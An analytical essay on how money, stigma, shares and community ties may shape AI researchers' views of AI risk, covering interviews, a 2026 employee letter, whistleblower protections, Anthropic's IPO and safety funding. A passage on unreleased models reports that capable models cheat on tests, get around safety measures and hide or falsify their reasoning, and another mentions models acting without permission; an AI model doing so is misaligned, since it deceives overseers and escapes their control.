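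Sceptics pointed instead to investors, who reward large claims. A startup founder said the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, which means managing investors' expectations. A professor from China told the interviewers that companies there are "very application oriented" and just want to make some money with AI. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that the need for money doesn't lead to a belief in explosive progress everywhere, perhaps because Chinese investors want to hear something different.

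There is better evidence that academics fear ridicule than that they fear losing funding. The student who spoke of being taken for a crackpot was at a university, as was a professor who described scepticism as part of academic culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Academics have some reason to be sceptical, after decades of AI promises that came to nothing. The remark that people in universities can't discuss the subject without losing funding came from a scientist at a frontier lab, and none of the academics quoted in the paper reported losing funding this way.

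The stigma around safety research also seems to be fading. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of safety researchers to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But she also said safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years.

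### What lab staff can discuss and what they can publish

Every current lab scientist in the study described regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One said that the company's leaders share their own worries and encourage staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI take part. The atmosphere seems more open than the one the academics described, but encouragement from leaders may also make some conclusions more comfortable than others. For example, someone who thinks the discussion is overblown might find it awkward to say so to a chief executive who keeps raising it.

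A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that papers and blog posts went through an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how the work would look. People then avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

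So a lab can encourage its staff to raise worries in meetings while discouraging them from publishing those worries. Its leaders may still warn the public about catastrophe, and Transformer argues that they do this to present their own company as the responsible one. If both accounts are right, the review process mostly holds back specific findings about a company's own products, and those findings would be more useful to outsiders than another general warning.

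### Expecting fast progress without fearing it

Field found that the interviewees disagreed about whether AI could improve itself past human level and, independently, about whether the outcome would be good or bad. An investor's enthusiasm could therefore push a researcher towards believing in rapid progress without making them more afraid of it.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth at some point, so at least 11 of the doubters still considered automation a top risk. The most common concern was that faster progress would make every other danger harder to handle, which could happen without explosive growth. Still, most of those who had little concern about automated research but didn't rule out explosive growth were academics.

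Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in June 2026 about off-the-record, hour-long interviews with frontier lab researchers, some of them friends and others strangers. Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, and that it was a scary time because few jobs would be left. A company would hardly want its staff to tell customers this, so the answers are some evidence of sincerity. But they concern jobs, and a researcher can expect mass unemployment while thinking extinction very unlikely.

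A few influential people in AI told Sun that they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in control, or even preferred that they didn't. One asked, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant people. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs, but it complicates comparisons of risk beliefs. Someone who expects AI to take over and welcomes it might give a very low probability of catastrophe, while a colleague with the same expectations but ordinary values would give a very high one.

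### How a safety community forms its views

In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying people who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange later collapsed. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describes an AI safety "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Much of it grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

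One account begins with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethics of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines smarter than people, and finds forums that discuss the same ideas. Later the student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums. At each step the student learns something and meets fewer people who see things differently.

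Ahmed described more of the route into AI safety in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs it says could help prevent catastrophe. Fellowships and boot camps introduce newcomers to each other. Members post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's work, because they think time is short. Prizes presumably have a similar effect, since entrants must guess what the judges will find convincing.

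Recruitment can become a goal in itself. *Now what?*, an essay on how to build the field, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which someone who recruits two people like themselves has supposedly doubled their impact. It points out that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research. People who look for recruits like themselves will also tend to find people who already share their outlook, much as Schneider's model predicts.

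Money brings in people from outside the community. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors had used FTX grants to take a semester off teaching, without looking into the ideas that motivated the funding. Ahmed had also seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. If such omissions are common, outsiders may mistake one community's opinion for several independent opinions.

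Some parts of the community are also hard to enter. To join the Alignment Forum, an online venue for research on making AI do what people intend, a newcomer has to earn the trust of existing members, and Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, Field's co-author and an AI professor in Montreal, once listed the reasons safety researchers gave for avoiding mainstream academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Staying within a small group saves time when a field moves quickly, but it leaves fewer people to catch a mistake the whole group shares.

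Yet much of what Ahmed describes is true of most fields. Economists also have a canon and fellowships, and they review their friends' papers. Ahmed told Overthink that the community's think tanks and polling organisations do what such institutions have always done. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed were "very earnest", and many seemed to want somewhere to discuss AI risk without stigma. Ridicule in universities is therefore partly responsible for the safety community's insularity, because people who can't raise a worry with their colleagues will look for others who share it.

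*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that a monoculture is dangerous but objects that Ahmed's study proposes no standards that would prevent one. It suggests a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials, so that outsiders could check their claims without having to trust them.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining the field as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, rather than tying it to catastrophe. Under their definition, Ahmed's community is only one part of AI safety. The definition also affects the comparison between jobs. Someone who studies bias in hiring software would count as a safety researcher, so the average safety researcher would probably look less alarmed even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

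There is also evidence that the community responds to events. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of forum posts about AI risk, found that after ChatGPT's release the discussion moved from abstract scenarios about superintelligence towards the misuse of existing systems. A closed group repeating its founding texts would be unlikely to change topic so readily. But ChatGPT also attracted many new people to the subject, so the shift could have come from them rather than from older members changing their views.

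The interviewers have opinions too. Ahmed considers the catastrophic scenarios speculative and told Hendrix that policymakers who spend time on them are neglecting problems they could solve. By the end of the project, Field found the case for concern "harder to dismiss than when I started". Field also did most of the interpretation of the transcripts alone, and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions for the charts. Neither study reports having a second person independently check the interviewer's reading of the answers.

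### Experts who share a worry and disagree about the rest

*Big Picture AI Safety*, based on Euan McLean's interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found more disagreement than he had expected. This suggests that the safety community does not simply hand its members a set of beliefs. Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the field's standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a slow collapse of human institutions. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, while four leaned towards something quite different. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, common answers included insularity and too little independent thought.

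McLean's method probably exaggerated the disagreement. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and asked them to set aside what others thought and answer from their own picture of the world. In everyday work, they may defer to each other much more.

One critic objected that most of the 17 worked for frontier labs, Open Philanthropy, or groups close to it, and that the sample therefore left out several more pessimistic organisations besides MIRI. Others replied that McLean had never called the sample representative, and that it isn't clear what a representative sample would be. Choosing safety workers at random would give a different picture of the field from choosing them by influence.

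McLean approached only people who took existential risk seriously, and they still disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen and what to do about it. Their disagreement is easier to explain if people join the field because they share one worry than if everyone copies a few leaders. It doesn't rule out that they copied the worry itself, which is the belief that matters most here.

### Deference, doubt and departure

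Safety researchers have a norm against deference, but it has drawbacks. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalled hearing as a newcomer that it was important to form an "inside view" instead of working on something because smarter people cared about it. Nanda found this so stressful that he almost gave up on entering the field. The norm may encourage independent thought, but it may also drive away people who remain unsure, leaving a field whose members feel they have each worked out the answer for themselves.

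Some insiders have become less convinced by the classic arguments for AI risk, and evidently they could criticise them openly and remain in the community. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that many people in the community, Garfinkel included, had grown more sceptical of these arguments over two or three years, at least partly because of new criticism. Garfinkel was replying to a participant who objected that others had noticed the flaws earlier, and agreed that some people had written good critiques more than a decade before.

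Lukas Trötzmüller wrote in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* that many people he had talked to informally in the wider effective altruism movement also doubted the importance of AI safety. He thought some had well-reasoned objections, while others relied on arguments that had already been convincingly refuted, and had stopped thinking about the subject without coming across the refutation. That is close to what Trammell's filter would produce, although Trötzmüller himself judged which refutations were convincing. These conversations led him to interview 22 sceptics in the movement, which he hoped would encourage more discussion between the two sides.

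The philosopher Émile Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement, much of it working on AI safety, before becoming one of its fiercest critics. In a 2026 comment on Transformer's website, a reader wrote that people in safety organisations who don't share the "doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". The comment is anonymous and nobody can check it, but it describes the same kind of pressure that the PhD student described in universities, except that here it favours the belief that AI is dangerous.

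Critics of the safety community also report such pressure. The editors of the journal issue that published Ahmed's paper told Hendrix that reviewers at other venues had complained that some of the issue's papers were too negative about the computing community.

### From stories to numbers

Interviews can reveal pressures that a survey designer might not have thought of, but they are poor at measuring how common those pressures are. All seven current lab scientists told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work. These seven were far from a random sample, since they had agreed to spend up to an hour talking about the subject. Even seven randomly chosen lab scientists would all say yes about one time in 20 if only 65 percent of lab scientists regularly discussed it.

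People may also recognise a pressure more readily in others than in themselves. Lab staff attributed their own confidence to experience, while sceptics attributed it to investors. Lab staff attributed academic silence to fear, while a professor described it as a habit of criticism. Each account may be accurate, but the litigants in Babcock and colleagues' experiments also expected bias only from the other side.

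An anonymous survey could follow up on these stories by asking researchers at labs, universities and safety organisations whether they had kept quiet about AI risk at work in the past year and, if so, whether they had been afraid of seeming too worried or not worried enough. Comparing the three groups' answers would show where self-censorship is most common and which beliefs people keep to themselves.

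## What lab employees sign, give up and say when they leave

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about AI systems that may soon do AI research themselves. They warned that such systems could advance faster than people can understand or control them, and asked the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a pause. By 2 August the blogger Willison was reporting 1,324 signatures.

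*Pacing the Frontier*, by the online user akrolsmir (2026), records the list as it stood on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that Anthropic had 4,747 employees in June, so about 11 percent of them had signed. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026), so between 4 and 7 percent of its employees had signed. Google and Meta are far larger, and most of their employees don't build frontier models, so a percentage would mean little.

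Employees who didn't sign the letter may still have been worried. Some had presumably not seen it by then, and others may have thought it too weak to sign.

Signing the letter probably carried little risk for most of those who did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, and called pacing "in everyone's interest". An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's chief executive. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so some of them evidently thought signing publicly could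 hurt them, perhaps with future employers or strangers online.

The letter didn't commit the companies to much either. The signatories wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. A slowdown that bound everyone would leave the labs in roughly the same positions relative to each other, and the leading labs might even welcome one. A chief executive who signs gives up nothing until governments build the tools and use them.

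A signature is also weak evidence of how dangerous the person thinks AI is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented when he signed that the current pace of development wasn't yet dangerous. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, described building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them as "insane and suicidal". Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment. Some of these comments were riskier than the signature, such as one from Swante Scholz at Google: "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

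### Giving up shares to speak freely

Two years earlier, some OpenAI employees had stood to lose much more by speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or disclose that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused, though he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

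Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause embarrassed him. The company then dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo couldn't have known this when he refused, so his decision is unusually good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent, though his willingness to lose money doesn't show that this estimate is accurate.

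OpenAI's terms also made it hard to interpret former employees' silence. Someone who had left and said nothing about risk by May 2024 might have been unconcerned, or worried but bound by the terms they had signed. The public statements of former staff were therefore a censored sample of opinion at OpenAI.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

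Eleven of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. In 2026, about three quarters of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names. Speaking about risk may have become safer by then, but the 2026 signatories were also asking the government to do something their employers supported, whereas the 2024 signatories were demanding concessions from their employers.

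The 2024 group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It bars frontier developers from punishing staff who assess or manage safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

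These protections don't cover employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, or anyone who goes straight to the public. Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. A researcher who thinks a lab's plans are lawful but reckless, and says so online, still has little legal protection.

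### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. About six weeks later he resigned, with a much harsher judgement. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

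Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. People who leave a company usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest, so how much leaving cost him depends on how many he had earned. He would still profit from any shares he kept if the company did well, so criticizing it was also against his interest.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon publicly but kept their jobs. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These admissions are more awkward for Anthropic than a general warning that AI might kill everyone, which critics can read as advertising. It is hard to see what a company gains when the head of its alignment research says it has no plan, especially when it is about to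 sell shares to the public.

Hubinger's remarks don't seem to have cost him his position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. He was also hardly defying his chief executive, since he was quoting an essay by Amodei when he wrote later in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. If Anthropic's staff can say such things without being punished, their warnings are less of a sacrifice than they look, but their quieter colleagues are also less likely to be keeping silent out of fear.

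Hubinger soon clarified that Anthropic's own risk report puts the danger from present AI very low, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. (They put his own estimate of the risk at under 10 percent, but the post that Nolan quotes puts it above 10.) This makes his conduct easier to understand, because someone who fears the systems of five years from now can work on today's without feeling in immediate danger, and may hope to have solved the problem by then.

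### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Mills's article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

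The sources gave technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on those tests, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers had also relied on models' written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. If the staff had seen this happen, their alarm may come mostly from knowledge that people without access to unreleased models lack.

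Employees who talk to reporters about unreleased models risk their jobs, and they stand to lose money if their company can't sell its best products. Both facts make the sources more believable. But "many employees" could mean fifty people or several thousand, and the sources were people familiar with the debates, who may not all have worked at either company. The financial interest isn't entirely clear either, because Mills describes one proposal under which the labs would keep the strongest models to themselves and sell what the models produce, which might make a lab a great deal of money.

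Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's claim that the most senior people at Anthropic are the most worried. The employees and Marks may have had different executives in mind, since Mills spoke to people from more than one company. An executive could also worry more than anyone about superintelligence in general and still be the most eager to release the next model.

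### Why people who see the danger keep building

Bénabou's theory of shared denial predicts more denial where colleagues' fortunes are tied together. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's employees had a great deal of money tied up in one company, yet about one in nine of them had signed a public warning by the end of its first day. This doesn't look like a workplace in denial about the danger of AI. Sorting may explain why, if the company has attracted enough worried people to outweigh any pressure towards comforting beliefs. Coxon's description of OpenAI fits Bénabou's theory better, but it is one former employee's impression of several thousand people.

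The theory might still apply to a different belief, since an employee can accept that AI may kill everyone but deny that their own work makes this more likely. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff similarly think they have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely because no rival would be as careful. Others say they can influence decisions from the inside, or that useful safety research requires access to the best models.

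The argument about competitors can be right if a careful lab reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race more than the added haste increases it. Suppose that if the lab stays out, a rival builds superintelligence first, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab joins, it has a one in three chance of winning, and if it wins the chance of catastrophe is only 10 percent. Joining then lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 13.3 percent. But another strong competitor may make everyone hurry. If the haste adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to about 15.3 percent, and the lab would have done better to stay out. With these figures, joining increases the overall risk if the haste adds more than about 1.7 points.

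Nobody knows either number, so someone who wants to keep a job at a lab can easily settle on convenient estimates, which is the main reason to suspect rationalisation. Anthropic's history can support either side. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought they would be more responsible, and they created another leading competitor in the race they had warned about. But Anthropic was also the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, in June 2026, according to Axios. Such a warning from a leading lab probably carries more weight in Washington than one from people who had refused to build AI.

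The companies' conduct since the letter has been mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Yet on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's prospectus for investors that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. On his reading, Amodei had asked for tools to slow the automation of AI research while his company was telling investors how much it depended on that automation.

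None of this contradicts the letter, since its signatories had said that no company could slow down alone. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma can see exactly how bad the outcome will be and still do best by racing. Racing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a lab is in denial or that its staff's warnings are insincere.

Labs could sacrifice more by delaying their models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Long delays that let a rival get ahead would be much better evidence of how seriously labs take the risk than anything their executives have signed.

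Employees could show whether influence from within is their real reason for staying by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company ignoring a particular safety test or breaking a promise. An employee who finds a new reason to stay after that happens is probably rationalising, but it would be hard to say the same of one who leaves.

### Whether to pay risk evaluators in shares

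Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million, though the money is unevenly spread. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and about 600 early employees had more than $100 million.

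A decision that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee over $4 million on paper. This matters most for people whose decisions might move the price a lot, such as those who can stop the release of a new model. An ordinary engineer who posts a warning online will barely move it.

Well before the shares were listed, some people who worried about AI risk had proposed that labs pay cash to their risk evaluators, who judge whether a model is safe enough to build or release. Labs pay most of their staff, including these evaluators, partly in shares, so an evaluator who raises the alarm may lose a large sum. The evidence is also often ambiguous, and the advisers studied by Gneezy and colleagues deceived themselves most easily when they had some excuse for giving the answer that paid.

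When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help work out how its model Claude should behave, he had to decide whether to accept shares. He acknowledged that money might distort his judgement, and that even if it didn't, what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. He thought the problem was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence.

Carlsmith accepted the shares anyway, at least for now. The amount was too large for him to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, and he also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, and to give up the shares later if he came to think he should. He was unusually frank that some of his reasons were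 selfish. But his plan relies on him to notice when his own conflict of interest has become too serious.

One critic replied that, as a basic precaution, someone who evaluates Claude should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. Another Anthropic employee, who had legally pledged half of their own shares to charity, thought the shares had hardly any effect on their decisions. The employee argued that friends and colleagues matter far more, and that just choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's outlook on AI at least ten times as much as the shares do. That may be true, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and a large social bias is a weak reason to accept a financial one as well.

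Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). Someone who plans to donate a fortune still wants it to be large, and may find it easier to excuse a risky decision that pays for malaria nets than one that pays for personal luxuries.

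Better objections to paying evaluators in cash concern their influence on colleagues. An evaluator who owns shares and still calls for a halt is arguing against their own financial interest, which colleagues should find more convincing. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who will lose money alongside them than to someone who looks like an outside inspector. Supporters of cash reply that a company should act on an evaluator's findings regardless of whether the evaluator loses money by reporting them. A good system would work that way, but no one can assume that every lab has one. The public would probably find an evaluator with no shares easier to trust, because outsiders often can't tell which statements help a company.

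Expense is a weak objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares. In 2024, one participant in the debate estimated that mid-level researchers and engineers at large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in shares. On those figures, replacing the shares of 100 evaluators with cash would cost under $60 million a year. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in Anthropic's accounts. The larger cost would fall on the evaluators, who would miss the gains if the shares rose as steeply as Anthropic's have.

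If evaluators are paid in cash instead of shares, and also paid less overall, fewer people who care about money will want the job. Those who still want it will tend to have other reasons, the strongest being a belief that AI is very dangerous. A lab that makes this change to remove a bias towards reassurance could therefore end up selecting evaluators who are inclined towards alarm. Paying cash equal to the value of the shares would limit this effect, though it wouldn't attract people who mainly hope to get rich from the shares.

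Anthropic already applies a similar principle to its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members are meant to be "financially disinterested" can choose a majority of the directors. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and they are among the people who would lose the most money if Anthropic stopped.

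## Who pays for research and advocacy on AI risk

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They set up Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports totals for technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff wrote that they expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion for AI grants that year and dozens of other donors to add to that.

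Those other donors are smaller but growing. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, about a sixth of Coefficient's total. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026.

A few people also make most of the decisions. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Coefficient has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. In Holman and Bruner's model, a funder can change a field's conclusions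 just by backing researchers whose methods it likes. AI safety researchers whom Coefficient turns down have few other funders to apply to.

Funding for AI safety and investment in AI labs also sometimes come from the same people. Moskovitz, whose fortune has funded much of the research meant to keep labs safe, was an early investor in Anthropic, a frontier lab. Coefficient is preparing for a possible wave of new donors. If Anthropic's co-founders give away the shares they have pledged, many safety organisations may come to depend on the value of those shares.

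### Company money in labs and universities

Labs' spending on their own safety teams is much harder to determine, since they don't usually publish separate budgets for them. Public promises are a poor guide to what the teams receive. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team responsible never received it, according to people familiar with the matter. Lab safety teams depend on a single employer for their funding, computing power and access to the models they study.

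University researchers have more varied sources of money, but technology companies fund many of them. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) traced the funding of AI faculty at four leading North American universities in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They found that more than half of those whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies. That figure is old and doesn't distinguish a small gift from a whole laboratory's budget.

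Companies also influence academics by offering them jobs. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. A professor who takes no company money may still have students who hope to work at an AI lab, and may need a company's models or computers for experiments.

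### Election money

People who made their money in AI funded much of the campaign spending on both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 US elections. They gave mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that it has raised $80.8 million, of which $75 million (93 percent) came from four people: Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), the main committee's report to the federal election regulator, shows receipts of $25 million for January to March. All of it came from Andreessen and Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million on 11 February.

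On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action and its super PACs want stronger AI safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. The company may well be the largest donor, but it had provided only about a quarter of the June total, and the nonprofit doesn't have to name its other donors.

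Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its $40 million to influence elections. This restriction may matter less than it appears, since a group that gets $20 million for public education can spend its other money on something else. Anthropic's employees, however, gave $3.15 million directly to the super PACs in May and June, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. That is nearly as much as the $3.41 million that Public First's main committee received in total from April to June, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026).

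Trackers differ on which side spent more. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries together, $170.5 million of it from cryptocurrency, which leaves a similar amount, about $79.5 million, for AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, used another tracker and counted $27.9 million on the industry side and $44.4 million on the other side. Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future alone is $37.6 million, which is more than Gage's total for the industry side.

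Gage's larger figure combines money from two groups with different worries. Besides Public First, it includes committees funded partly by tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. These committees mainly object to who controls AI, so their money is a poor measure of how many people fear extinction.

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

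Federal races account for only part of the total. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes a separate effort through four super PACs, all funded by Meta. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the election. Coefficient's expected AI grants for the year are more than five times that amount, but less than half a percent of what Anthropic employees' shares were worth when trading began.

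### The charge that safety researchers are paid to be alarmed

Funding for AI safety rises with alarm about AI. The head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking says the first reason to spend more is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. If everyone were convinced that the danger was remote, much of this money would presumably go to global health or farm animals, which Coefficient also funds. Safety jobs have also become better paid, and Coefficient encourages the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talent.

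The usual reply is that safety researchers could earn more at a lab. These figures, from job advertisements, general salary levels and estimates by people arguing about the question online, are approximate:

| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| US computer science PhD student | $40,000 to $50,000 |
| US computer science professor | around $200,000 |
| Senior researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | up to $450,000 |
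| Researcher on severe risks at OpenAI | $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares worth perhaps $500,000 |
| Mid-level researcher or engineer at a large lab (2024) | $800,000 to $900,000, including shares |

A technical researcher earning $300,000 at a nonprofit could more than double that at a lab, so greed is a poor explanation for choosing the nonprofit. The pay gap depends mostly on whether someone works at a lab, whatever they believe about AI risk. Labs hire safety researchers too, and someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous can take one of those jobs without changing their mind.

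Bias depends on how much a person would lose by changing their mind. An engineer such as Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to work at Microsoft and Google, could probably go back to industry. A campaigner or fundraiser whose whole reputation rests on warning about AI would find it much harder to move to another field.

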